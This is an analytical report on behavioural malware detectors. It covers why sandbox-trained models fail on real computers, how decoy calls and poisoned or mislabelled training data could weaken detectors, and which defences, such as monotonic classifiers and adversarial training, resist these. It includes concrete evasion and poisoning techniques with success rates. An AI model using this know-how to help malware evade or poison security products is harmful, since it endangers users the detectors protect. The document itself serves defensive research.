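Programs also behave differently from one computer to another. Kaya and colleagues measured the distance between traces, where values near 0 mean the traces are almost identical. For the WannaCry ransomware, the average distance was 0.16 within one sandbox and 0.11 within the other, but 0.44 between real computers. For programs from the browser maker Opera, it was less than 0.1 within either sandbox, but 0.69 between real computers.

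The sandbox-trained model's confidence fell as traces became less similar to those from the sandbox. It scored traces of the Emotet malware at about 90% when they were fairly close to the sandbox versions and about 60% when they were more distant. At a threshold of 80%, it would detect Emotet on some computers and miss it on others, even without decoys.

Part of the variation comes from how people use a program. The launcher for the game platform Roblox sometimes downloads a long list of game files and sometimes starts a game. The endpoint-trained model gave the downloads an average score of 26% and the game launches 38%. One sandbox recorded only a download, and the other recorded almost nothing, probably because the launcher had no internet access. A model trained on those recordings has no example of what most users do with the program.

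Sandboxes also leave artefacts in traces, and Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 of them. One sandbox, for example, apparently had the Chinese web browser Sogou Explorer preinstalled. Malware that infects other programs attacked the browser, so its name appeared in the traces of 9% of the training programs from that sandbox, all of them malicious. On real computers, it appeared in the traces of 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. A model that learned to associate the name with malware would do well in that sandbox but gain nothing elsewhere.

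Some malware stops when it detects a sandbox, so very short sandbox traces often come from malware. The sandbox-trained model learned to give the shortest traces higher scores, but short traces on real computers are no more likely to be malicious than longer ones. About a fifth of endpoint traces contained fewer than ten actions, and the model caught only 15% of the malware among them.

This bias could make padding more effective, because if a model treats short traces as suspicious, adding almost any harmless actions might lower a trace's score by making it longer. Kaya and colleagues didn't test this. A defender could check a detector for the same bias by comparing its scores with the lengths of the traces it scored.

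### Small gains from better training

Kaya and colleagues tried three remedies and combined them where they helped. For models trained on sandbox data, they matched the proportions of malware families in the training set to those seen on real computers, which raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving every family equal weight made detection slightly worse, perhaps because there were hundreds of families and some family labels were wrong.

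For models trained on endpoint traces, they replaced yes-or-no labels with soft labels, which express how sure the labeller is. A program that d antivirus engines flag gets the label

min((d/20)^0.75, 1).

A program that six engines flag gets a label of about 0.41 instead of 1, so the model is penalised less for scoring it as benign. Programs that at least 20 engines flag keep the label 1. Soft labels raised the count-based model's detection rate from 49.5% to 50.6% and the hybrid's from 43.5% to 49.2%. The hybrid's larger gain may be because that model, which is more complex, had been fitting wrong labels more closely.

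The third remedy, invariant learning, trains a model to respond in the same way to two traces of one program, recorded in two sandboxes or on two real computers. Training penalizes differences between the model's internal representations of the two traces, which discourages the model from relying on features that exist on only one machine. This raised the sandbox-trained model from 20.0% to 21.6% and the endpoint-trained model from 50.6% to 51.8%. The endpoint-trained model's gain amounts to about five more malicious programs out of 400.

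Invariant learning reduced the variation in scores between traces of the same program more for benign software than for malware. For the endpoint-trained model, the typical spread fell from 5.6 percentage points to 0.8 for benign programs but stayed at about 10 for malware. Malware's behavior may vary too much, since some of it follows orders from a remote server or acts only when it finds a particular weakness.

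Kaya and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects unfamiliar traces instead of classifying them. They set it to reject 15% of the sandbox test traces, but on real computers it rejected 68% of the malicious traces and 46% of the benign ones. The sandbox-trained model still detected only 26% of the malware that remained.

Adding endpoint data helped more than any of these techniques. In one experiment, the detection rate was 35% when training on a quarter of the data, 41% on half and 46% on all of it. A large vendor has far more data than Kaya and colleagues did, so its models may do considerably better. The researchers doubt that data alone would close the gap with sandbox results, because difficult programs and changing behaviour would remain.

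### What the low baseline means for decoys

The endpoint study measured how detectors perform without deliberate decoys, though Kaya and colleagues expect that an attacker could also mislead their models by adding dummy actions. The data come from one vendor's customers in 2018 and lack network activity. Detection rates may be quite different today, but the reasons for the gap between sandboxes and real computers probably still apply.

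A product can catch most malware even if its behavioural detector is weak. If the earlier stages catch 95% of malware and the behavioural detector catches half of the rest, the product catches 97.5%. Unit 42's 12 alerts for 12 samples are therefore compatible with a behavioural model that misses much of what reaches it.

The low baseline detection rate limits how much harm decoys can do at this stage. Laboratory studies usually count evasion only among malware that the detector caught without decoys. If a detector catches 49 of 100 malicious programs on real computers, decoys can hide at most those 49, because the other 51 escape anyway. Some of the 49 may score just above the threshold and be easy to hide, while others may score so high that decoys make little difference. The detection rate alone is not enough to work out the proportions.

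It also makes field reports harder to interpret. Suppose an investigator finds that malware with LLM-written filler escaped a behavioural detector on half the computers it reached. The filler may have helped, but a detector like the one in the endpoint study would miss about half of the malware that reached it even without filler. As with Outflank's loaders, only a test with and without the filler could show whether it helped, and the investigator would have to repeat the test on several similar computers.

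## How decoys could contaminate the data detectors are trained on

Malware that escapes a behavioural detector can also weaken the detector that replaces it. Vendors regularly retrain their models because malware and ordinary software both change, and some of the new training data comes from customers' computers. If a vendor labels the missed malware as benign, the next model trains on its trace as an example of benign behaviour. Even a correctly labelled trace can do harm if it is full of harmless calls, because the model may learn to associate those calls with malware.

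### From telemetry to a new model

Suppose a program reads harmless files for several minutes and then steals passwords. The endpoint agent records some of this activity and sends it to the vendor. *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) describes how security products collect activity without a firm limit but can process only a limited amount. A large number of harmless reads might therefore leave the vendor with a record that omits the theft.

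API hammering can likewise leave a sandbox trace that contains only the delaying calls. The vendor may still know the file is malware and label the trace as malicious, so a model trained on many such traces would learn to associate the delaying calls with malware.

Security companies also often rely on crowdsourced feeds for training data because they need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, including a wide range of benign software, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Anyone can submit files to these feeds, which also provide verdicts from many antivirus engines.

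If a vendor labels traces by these verdicts, every trace of a file inherits the file's label. Decoy code that never runs could then still affect behavioural training data. If it caused most antivirus engines to miss a file, the vendor might run the file in a sandbox and label the resulting trace benign. This probably wouldn't happen often. Even after the changes in *Learning to Look Benign*, an average of 22 engines still flagged each file, far above Kaya and colleagues' cut-off of five.

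After labelling, the vendor filters the data, trains a new model, tests it and releases it to customers. A decoy-filled trace could do harm at any of these stages.

| Stage | What could go wrong | A check that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The record contains the decoys but not the harmful calls | Mark incomplete traces |
| Labelling | Antivirus engines miss the file, so its trace counts as benign | Scan the file again later |
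| Filtering | Many variants of one program pass as separate examples | Group similar traces and limit their weight |
| Retraining | The model learns misleading associations | Train a second model without the new source and compare |
| Release | Good average accuracy hides errors on a few programs | Compare the old and new models on trusted traces |

### Two opposite errors

Consider an invented detector that gives each call a weight, the natural logarithm of

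(share of malware traces with the call) / (share of benign traces with the call).

The detector adds up the weights of the calls in a trace. A call with weight w multiplies the odds that the program is malware by eʷ, so a call with weight 0 is no evidence either way.

| Call and training data | Share of malware traces | Share of benign traces | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless call, no decoys | 2% | 2% | 0 |
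| Harmless call, used as a decoy | 30% | 2% | 2.7 |
| Malicious call, correct labels | 10% | 0.01% | 6.9 |
| Malicious call, 1% of the benign set is missed malware | 10% | 0.11% | 4.5 |

When malware authors use the harmless call as a decoy, benign programs that make the same call look more suspicious to the detector. If the other evidence puts the odds that a benign program is malware at 1 to 100, the new weight multiplies those odds by 15, raising the estimated probability from 1% to 13%. Of 10,000 benign programs, 200 would make the call and have their odds multiplied this way.

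The weight the model gives the call accurately reflects its training data, since the call really has become more common in malware. The weight also helps the model catch other programs that use the same decoy. But attackers can switch to other decoys, and until the vendor retrains the model, the weight then counts mainly against legitimate software. Raising the call's frequency in malware from 2% to 30% would also take a very large campaign, because about 29% of the malware traces would have to contain the decoy.

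Missed malware has the opposite effect and makes harmful behaviour look less suspicious. Among a million correctly labelled benign traces, 100 would contain the malicious call. If 1% of the set is missed malware, 99 honest traces and 1,000 malicious ones contain it. The benign share becomes

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.11%.

The call now multiplies the odds of malware by 91 instead of 1,000. If the other evidence about a program puts those odds at 1 to 1,000, the estimated probability that it is malware falls from 50% to about 8%.

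The same mislabelled traces would barely change the weight of the decoy call. If 30% of the missed malware contained it, the call's share of the benign set would rise from 2% to 2.28%, and its weight would fall from 2.7 to 2.6. Wrong labels most reduce the weight of calls that benign programs almost never make, which are also the strongest evidence of malware.

An error rate of 1% is plausible. About 3.5% of the programs in Kaya and colleagues' endpoint data were malware, so a vendor that treated every program in that data as benign would have had a more contaminated training set than the one in the example. Real vendors probably label their training data more carefully, and most models don't use such simple weights. But any model that learns from these frequencies faces the same two risks.

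### An attack on behaviour traces

The most relevant experiment on behavioural data dates from 2014. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by sandbox traces. Analysts can use these groups to recognise new families and write signatures for them. In the tested configuration, Malheur checked only whether each kind of event occurred, and it merged two groups if any member of one was close enough to any member of the other.

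The simulated attacker copied real malware traces and added events, without removing any, until each copy lay between two groups, which could make Malheur merge the groups. In a collection of malware from 2009 and earlier, poisoned traces equal to 2% of the data (about 30 traces, judging by the size of the test set) reduced the number of groups from 40 to 5. At 5%, a single group remained.

Adding events at random had no effect, because the traces were too far from the existing groups to connect them. Deliberately chosen events were less effective on malware from 2013, where they never merged all the groups. Biggio and colleagues suggest this was because the data had fewer kinds of event, which gave the attacker fewer ways to construct a connecting trace.

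The simulated attacker knew the whole dataset and Malheur's settings. A language model that writes filler without this knowledge would be closer to the random additions. The researchers also edited recorded features instead of running changed programs. Malheur sorts malware into families and doesn't separate it from benign software, so the experiment shows that added behaviour can corrupt an analysis tool, but not that it can make an endpoint detector miss malware.

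### When the labels are correct

The newer experiments use static features, but they give a better idea of what poisoning requires. Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor, a pattern that the trained model treats as a sign of benign software. Their simulated attacker added the pattern to benign files, which antivirus engines correctly labelled as benign, and later added it to malware.

With 6,000 such files, or 1% of the training set, the most effective version of the attack cut one model's detection of the marked malware from 100% to less than 3%. This attacker could set any eight features at will. When the researchers limited the attack to the 17 features they could change without breaking the files, the model still caught between 56% and 83% of the marked malware, depending on how the attacker chose the pattern.

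In the behavioural equivalent, an attacker would distribute harmless programs that carry out an unusual routine, wait for vendors to train on them, and then put the same routine into malware. Severi and colleagues didn't test behavioural features. A language model could make the harmless programs easier to write, but scale would be a problem for the attacker, since contributing 1% of a training set of 100 million programs would take a million programs.

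Some vendors train on only some of the samples they receive. They use a drift detector, which finds new samples that differ from earlier training data, to choose what analysts should inspect and add to the next training set. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested backdoors against a classifier and a drift detector together. For an attack to succeed, the classifier had to label the malware benign, and the drift detector had to leave it out of the samples, usually 500, that it selected for inspection.

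Adding more poisoned samples sometimes made this attack less successful. Some of the drift detectors have to represent every training sample accurately enough to reconstruct it. As similar poisoned samples crowded the region around typical benign software, the network moved samples with the attacker's pattern further away. In one test, increasing the number of poisoned samples from 100 to 1,000 doubled the marked malware's average distance from the centre of the benign data. In a larger network, the distance hardly changed. Flooding a vendor with decoys can therefore make them easier to detect, but defenders can't rely on this.

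### When the labels are wrong

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz studied a defender who keeps adding new files to the training set. They added imports and sections from benign files to malware and measured the effect when the defender labelled it benign. When 2.85% of the data was poisoned, the share of malware the model caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0% after retraining.

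This overstates the damage, because the false-positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates the two classes across all thresholds, barely changed. The retrained model had a higher threshold, and lowering it would probably have recovered much of the lost detection. When the researchers labelled the same kind of files correctly, performance stayed stable. Correct labels may therefore prevent much of the harm from decoy-filled malware, but they don't stop a backdoor.

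An attacker may be able to cause wrong labels without access to the vendor's systems. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who made small changes to files that reversed antivirus verdicts but left most of the features used by machine-learning detectors intact. The researchers labelled these files with 13 antivirus engines and used them to train eight static detectors. They wanted the detectors to misjudge the original versions of 60 specific programs, half malicious and half benign.

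With 100 poisoned files per target, the attack succeeded for 92% of the targets on average. Each target's files made up 0.06% of the training set, and the files for all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. An older attack described in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) needed a 15% contamination rate to make a simple model miss more than 80% of selected malware, so the newer method is much more efficient.

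The technique worked less evenly on the real VirusTotal. Changes to 30 benign files raised the average number of engines that flagged them from 0 to 26, enough for many dataset builders to label them malicious. Changes to 30 malicious files lowered the average from 52 to 29, so their labels would normally have stayed the same. The evidence is therefore stronger that contaminated data could cause false alarms on legitimate software than that it could cause detectors to miss malware.

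The poisoned files also didn't need to run, because the detectors used only their contents. To poison behavioural training data in this way, an attacker would need the altered program to still run and leave a useful trace. The program wouldn't need to execute any decoys, because its original behaviour would carry the wrong label.

### Cases outside the laboratory

In the closest public case, attackers sent Microsoft fake traffic to build up a certificate's reputation. According to the abstract of Parikh and colleagues' talk, *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (InfoconDB, 2018), the fake telemetry was meant to make a set of malware samples look benign to the classifier. The traffic targeted Windows 8, and Microsoft's team first noticed it because its models had left an unusually high share of activity unclassified. The attackers had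 correctly guessed that time, traffic and certificates were important features, so the team's filtering models also used other features.

This is good evidence that attackers have tried to poison a vendor's training data through telemetry. However, the fake records concerned reputation rather than API call sequences, and Microsoft reports that it removed them before training.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case in which someone uploaded many variants of one ransomware program to VirusTotal. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers discovered this when they noticed an unusual rise in samples of the ransomware family, all with the same compile time. The copy of MITRE's entry hosted by Hack Liberty adds that the samples shared between 74% and 98% of their code. An automatic rewriting tool had produced them.

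According to Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, several vendors classified the rewriting tool's variants as ransomware, although most of the variants wouldn't run. The entry describes the datasets behind the vendors' models as poisoned, but it doesn't compare any model's performance before and after. Files that don't run add little or nothing to a behavioural training set. A language model could produce more varied files than the rewriting tool did, which would make a similar campaign harder to recognise.

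No public case appears to show decoy-filled traces poisoning a vendor's behavioural model. Vendors have little reason to publish such a failure, and an investigator would need their training data to confirm one, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### Protecting the training data

The most basic safeguard is provenance, a record of where each trace came from and who labelled it, when and on what grounds. With this record, a vendor can remove a bad source and retrain. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend separating public submissions from trusted internal collections and treating antivirus verdicts as only one source of labels. According to PromptRiskDB, MITRE ATLAS also lists provenance as a defence, along with cleaning the training data and validating the finished model.

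Delaying labels gives antivirus vendors time to recognise new malware. In the invented example, if a second scan after a few weeks reduced missed malware from 1% of the benign set to 0.1%, the malicious call's weight would recover from 4.5 to 6.2. But the model would lack the newest examples. A vendor could partly make up for this by giving recent traces a low weight in training until it has checked them again. Rescanning hasn't yet been tested against the attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, which leaves this to future work.

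A vendor can also limit how much of the training data comes from any one source or group of similar programs. Capping the decoy campaign at 5% of the malware traces would lower the harmless call's weight from 2.7 to about 1.2. Parikh and colleagues keep the proportions of the labels fixed during training, so a flood of malware can't change those proportions, but it could still crowd out other malware.

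Such limits reduce targeted poisoning but may not stop it. With 5 poisoned files per target instead of 100, the attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues still succeeded 56% of the time. The vendor also has to recognise which programs belong together. Code written by a language model may vary too much for tools that compare files, so it makes sense to compare traces as well. Traces stayed the same across Roedig and colleagues' rewritten scripts, but decoys that run and differ from copy to copy would make them harder to compare.

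Automatic filters have had mixed results. Dolejš and colleagues accepted a file for training only if three models, each using different features, agreed on it. This blocked 95.6% of the most heavily modified malware, but the lightly modified malware had done more damage in their poisoning test. The filter also rejected 15.5% of the clean data, which may include the unusual programs a detector most needs to learn from. A filter that Severi and colleagues tested removed all 6,000 poisoned files when the attacker's pattern was rare, but only about 200 when the pattern resembled common benign software. Six other defences reduced the success rate of Yang, Wang and colleagues' attack only from 92% to between 82% and 87%.

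Before release, the vendor can compare the old and new models on a holdout set, which is made up of traces it never uses for training. Average accuracy is a poor test for poisoning. Severi and colleagues' backdoor changed accuracy on ordinary files by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the attack on antivirus labels lowered average F1 by at most 0.15 points. A better test is to look for groups of programs whose scores have changed. In the invented example, a reviewer could compare the two models' scores for the 2% of benign programs that make the harmless call, and separately for known malware that makes the malicious one. A backdoor is harder to find this way because the holdout set may contain no malware with the attacker's pattern.

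The holdout set also needs labels from a more reliable source than the one used for the training data. If both sets of labels come from the same feed, they probably miss the same kinds of malware, and the evaluation counts the new model as correct when it classifies that malware as benign. Parikh and colleagues found a related problem in their own tests, where some features revealed the labels. After they removed the known cases, the measured detection rate fell from 92% to 82%.

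## Detectors built to resist added benign activity

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight reported that strings from a computer game could make malware look harmless to CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product that used a neural network to classify files. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the researchers claimed a success rate of over 83% when they added the strings to 384 known malware files. The vendor found a rate of 50% in its own tests, as reported in CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and stressed that the strings got past only one component of the product.

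Cylance had designed its model partly to let known legitimate software through, and files associated with the game apparently received special treatment. The strings never ran, so they would not have changed a behavioural trace. But a behavioural detector has the same weakness if it lets signs of benign software cancel signs of malware.

Cylance released a fix within three days. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, because the problem affects machine-learning models in general. A more lasting remedy is a model whose maliciousness score can't fall when an attacker adds something.

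### The monotonic condition

Let A and B be sets of features, and let s be a detector's malicious score. The detector is monotonic if

A ⊆ B implies s(A) ≤ s(B).

If one feature set contains another, the larger set must score at least as high. A program that reaches the threshold with the features in A will therefore still reach it, whatever features the attacker adds.

A sum of non-negative weights meets this condition. B's score is A's score plus the weights of the added features, so it can't be lower.

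If a detector's score is an average, adding features can lower it, even when every weight is non-negative. If L features have a total weight of S, adding one with weight w changes the average from S/L to (S + w)/(L + 1), which is lower whenever w is less than S/L. Neutral calls can therefore lower the score from a behavioural detector that averages over the length of a trace, even if the detector never counts a call as evidence of benign software.

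For the same reason, *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) uses the absolute count of each byte pattern, instead of its relative frequency, in its static detector's monotonic model.

### A monotonic detector and its cost

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a detector on this principle in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). One of them, David Wagner, had helped develop the mimicry argument sixteen years earlier. They started with 13 categories of features from VirusTotal reports and considered how easily an attacker could change each feature in either direction. For example, a program can easily read an extra file and ignore the contents, but ransomware can't easily stop reading and writing its victim's files.

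They kept eight categories, including the file, process and registry operations that a sandbox had recorded. The guarantee therefore covers some executed decoys as well as additions to a file. They also encoded the features so that easy changes could only raise the score:

- Instead of a raw count of files written, the detector received a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program wrote at least 32 files.
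- A missing signature from a trusted publisher counted as a sign of malware. An attacker can easily remove such a signature but can't easily obtain one.
- A library counted as the same feature whether the program declared it in the file or loaded it while running, so switching between the two made no difference.

The researchers could not fit sequences of API calls into this scheme. To see why, suppose a detector adds up a weight for each pair of consecutive calls. Inserting call c between a and b removes the pair ab and creates ac and cb, so the score changes by

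w(ac) + w(cb) − w(ab).

Inserting a call c between calls a and b replaces the pair ab with ac and cb. To ensure that this never lowers the score, w(ab) must be no greater than w(ac) + w(cb) for every call c that an attacker could insert. If even one harmless call gives both new pairs a weight of zero, ab can't have a positive weight, even if it is typical of malware. A monotonic detector of this kind would have to ignore much of the evidence in the order of calls.

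Incer and colleagues trained their detector on scans from before a given date and tested it on later scans, repeating this for five dates between 2013 and 2014. They compared it with an ordinary detector that used all the features. They also tested a combination that raised an alarm if either detector did, with both set to stricter thresholds.

| Detector | Malware caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
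| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotonic, restricted features | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Either of the two | 73% | about 1% |

The figures for the single detectors are averages over the five dates, while the combination's result comes from one date. On its own, the monotonic detector caught about 13 percentage points less malware. This drop includes the effects of both the discarded features and the constraint. The combination recovered most of the loss. Its monotonic half caught 56% of the malware, which no permitted addition could hide. Only the ordinary half caught the other 17 percentage points, so an attacker could still hide that malware with additions.

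The ordinary detector's advantage also shrank as the models aged, and regular retraining mattered more than the choice of detector. When the researchers trained both on data from before March 2013 and tested them on scans from June 2014, the ordinary detector caught 47% of the malware and the monotonic one 44%, both with false-positive rates of around 4%.

The guarantee applies only to features that reach the model, so API hammering that outlasts the sandbox can still defeat the detector. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data.

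### Monotonic models in a commercial product

Microsoft deployed its first monotonic models in late 2018, inspired by the work of Incer and colleagues. These were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability. The models use only signs of malware. Microsoft gives the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers had signed with a certificate from a trusted authority. An ordinary model may treat a valid certificate as evidence that a file is safe, but the monotonic models ignored it. Microsoft also presents them as protection against attacks like the one that used game strings.

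The monotonic models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs the two kinds side by side. In 2019 it used three monotonic models, and one of them blocked malware on an average of about 200,000 devices a month where no other model did. This is good evidence that the approach can add protection in a real product, but it comes from Microsoft itself, which gave no false-positive rate and didn't report how many of the blocked files contained added benign features.

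Microsoft's documentation still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among its cloud models. These classify files, so they don't make the behavioural detector's score monotonic. Incer and colleagues raised an alarm if either of their detectors did, so an alarm from the monotonic model always stood. In Microsoft's stacked ensembles, low scores from other models could outweigh it.

### Defences for call sequences

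Many behavioural detectors depend on the order of calls, so researchers have also studied defences that keep this information, although these offer no guarantee. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) compared several such defences on an LSTM detector like the one they had attacked in 2017. The simulated attackers could add up to 93 calls to each window of 140.

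In adversarial training, the defender adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data so that the model learns to recognise it. Rosenberg and colleagues replaced 14,000 malicious training examples, about half of the total, with versions that contained decoy calls.

The ensembles averaged the scores of nine networks. In one version, the networks read overlapping parts of the trace, each starting about ten calls after the one before. Decoys that mislead one network may then be in the wrong place to mislead another.

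The group's own method, sequence squeezing, simplifies the input by merging similar API calls. It represents each type of call as 32 numbers, much as Qu and colleagues did, and merges the types with the most similar numbers until 157 of the original 314 remain. For example, it merges two versions of the call that gets the user's name. The detector scores the original and simplified traces. If the scores differ by more than 0.18, the largest difference in the training data, the defender treats the trace as an attack. Merging further, to a third of the original types, combined unrelated calls and lowered accuracy by 7%.

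The table shows the share of altered malware that the detector still caught with each defence. The attacker in the second column knew both the detector and the defence, while the one in the third knew only the detector. The substitute attacker trained an imitation of the detector, and the random attacker added calls without guidance.

| Defence | Knew the detector and defence | Knew the detector | Used a substitute | Added random calls | False-positive rate |
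|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 0.89% |
| Adversarial training | 11% | 48% | 12% | 99% | 0.91% |
| Ensemble, same input | 20% | 48% | 73% | 85% | 0.81% |
| Ensemble, overlapping parts | 23% | 86% | 57% | 86% | 0.84% |
| Sequence squeezing | 39% | 87% | 49% | 99% | 0.99% |

Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise that their defences cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to about 15%, but the attacker in that test didn't know about the defence. When the attacker did know, 61% of the altered malware got past even sequence squeezing. That attacker was limited to ten attempts and might have done better with more.

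All the defences in the table did well against random calls, the nearest comparison for unguided filler. Another defence, not in the table, replaced each trace with the most similar one in the training data and scored that instead. It reduced detection of malware with random calls from 77% without any defence to 41%, probably because so much padding made the traces more similar to benign ones.

None of the defences in the table changed the false-positive rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. Sequence squeezing raised it the most and also reduced accuracy on unaltered programs from 91.8% to 90.8%. It requires two scores for each trace instead of one. The ensembles were slightly more accurate than the original detector but took nine times as much computation.

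Researchers disagree about adversarial training. It was the weakest defence in the table against guided attacks, even though the training data included examples of the same attacks. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) nevertheless call it the only technique that can make a model robust in practice. They studied a well-known antivirus company's model for analysing behaviour reports and found that adversarial training doesn't work on such reports without adaptation. One likely difficulty is that altered traces help training only if real programs could produce them, so the results depend heavily on how the defender generates the examples.

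### Learning which calls belong together

A program that reads a file has to open it first and usually closes it afterwards. Even if it checks the time between these steps, the calls still appear in the order open, read, close. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach Based on Critical Behavior Unit Learning*, where a behaviour unit is a group of calls that together serve one purpose.

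Their method first searches unaltered traces for short sequences of calls, or units, that help separate malicious from benign software. It then looks for these units in each new trace, allowing other calls in between, and discards every call that isn't part of a complete unit. In the example above, it would keep the open, read and close calls and drop the time checks. A transformer then analyses the calls within each unit and the relations between units.

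Inserted calls can't remove a unit from a complete trace, because the original calls are still there in the same order. This makes units much more stable than pairs of neighbouring calls. But the method isn't monotonic, because the transformer may lower the score when an attacker adds calls that form benign units. The detector also works on windows of fixed length, so added calls can push part of a unit into the next window.

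Zhan and colleagues tested the method on API calls from Android apps. They used a generative network to produce benign-looking fragments, then inserted these at random positions in malicious sequences. The table shows the share of malicious sequences that each detector caught.

| Detector | No decoys | 20% added calls | 40% added calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network | 99% | 80% | 61% |
| LSTM network after unit extraction | – | 94% | 81% |
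| Counts of critical calls, without their order | – | 92% | 90% |
| Zhan and colleagues' full method | 97% | 94% | 90% |

F1, which also accounts for false alarms, fell from 0.987 to 0.753 for the LSTM network and from 0.983 to 0.923 for the full method. On a collection of Linux system calls, the full method's F1 fell by about 10% as the share of added calls rose from 5% to 40%, a smaller drop than for the other defences tested.

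The simple counts did almost as well as the full method. They used the critical calls that the full method had identified, so most of the resistance seems to come from choosing the right calls rather than analysing their order.

The extra detections came with more false alarms. With 20% added calls, the reported precision implies that the LSTM network raised about 9 false alarms per 1,000 malicious test sequences without unit extraction and about 65 with it. The full method's false alarms also rose sharply once the tests included decoys, although the decoys changed only the malicious sequences. The likely reason is that unit extraction also removes calls that would have shown a benign sequence to be harmless. A fair comparison would hold the false-positive rate fixed.

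The attack was also fairly weak, since the attacker inserted the fragments at random positions and didn't adapt them to the defence. In the 2019 experiments, the attacker who knew the defence was the most effective.

Ordinary changes in software can be a bigger problem than decoys. When Zhan and colleagues trained their method on apps from 2013 and tested it on apps from the next four years, its F1 averaged only 0.719. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the method classified whole apps instead of single sequences. Still, it suggests that decoy-resistant detectors need regular retraining.

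### Learning what an attacker can change

Incer and colleagues' approach requires an expert to decide which features an attacker can change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) introduces ERDALT, a framework that learns this from examples of attacks.

Suppose a program can create a file with either of two equivalent calls, and the detector counts each. Replacing one call with the other lowers the first count by one and raises the second by one. If the attacker can swap the calls in both directions, a monotonic model can't safely use either count alone, but their total stays the same.

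ERDALT searches for such combinations automatically. Its first layer, L, calculates weighted sums of the original features, and training pushes these sums towards never falling under any known change δ:

L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known δ.

A series of changes adds up to δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ, and because L is linear, its output changes by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ). None of these terms is negative and the layers above L are monotonic, so the final score can't fall.

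This proof works only if the set of possible changes is finite and known during training. Counts fit this requirement well because adding a call always raises one count by one. Histograms of proportions do not, because the effect of an addition depends on what the program already contains. Gimenez and colleagues tested only static features of Windows files and left behavioural traces to future work.

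The researchers trained ERDALT on 1,033 altered files, using the features of EMBER, a common static benchmark. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files. The table gives the AUC (area under the ROC curve) for unaltered files.

| Model | AUC | Files that no attack could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
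| Random forest without the features that attacks could lower | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotonic network resisted fewer attacks than the ordinary one because EMBER's features include histograms, whose values an attacker can lower by adding content. A monotonic model is of little use unless its features are also monotonic.

ERDALT did much better, but 4% of the files still evaded detection, so the conditions of the proof didn't fully hold in practice. A simpler method did better than ERDALT on both measures. Gimenez and colleagues removed every feature that any known attack had lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. But this model has no guarantee against new attacks, because a random forest can treat an added feature as a sign of benign software.

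Strictly guaranteeing resistance weakened detection. Monotonic decision trees using 40 features that the researchers had chosen by hand to be hard to lower resisted every attack but had an AUC of 76.2%. Ordinary trees with the same features reached 92.3% and resisted attacks on 99% of the files, so most of the resistance in this test came from the choice of features.

### What each defence leaves open

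| Defence | Guarantee | Measured cost | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic detector | Added features can't lower the score | 13 points less detection at about 1% false positives | Removing or disguising harmful features |
| Adversarial training | None | Almost no extra false alarms in the 2019 test | New decoys fitted to the retrained model |
| Ensemble | None | No extra false alarms, nine times the computation | Decoys fitted to every model |
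| Sequence squeezing | None | False positives up from 0.89% to 0.99% | Decoys fitted to both versions of the trace |
| Critical behaviour units | None | Several times as many false alarms in one comparison | Probably decoys that form benign units |
| ERDALT | Known changes can't lower the score, if training meets the conditions | Not given as a false-positive rate | Changes missing from the training examples |

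Only the monotonic detector and ERDALT offer a guarantee, and neither guarantee covers the order of API calls. A defender who needs a behavioural detector that relies on order can currently choose only among methods that have resisted particular attacks.

Even a perfect defence against additions leaves an attacker free to hide the harmful part. Quiring and colleagues entered their detector in a 2020 competition run by Microsoft, in which five attackers tried to disguise 50 malicious files. The detector combined the monotonic model with several other models, signatures and checks for unused space in the file, and it flagged a file if any of these raised an alarm. Of the disguised files that still worked, 23% got past it, compared with 94% for the competition's own baseline. None of the files padded with benign content succeeded, but one team got all 50 through by encoding the harmful program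 inside another file, which removed the features the detector looked for.

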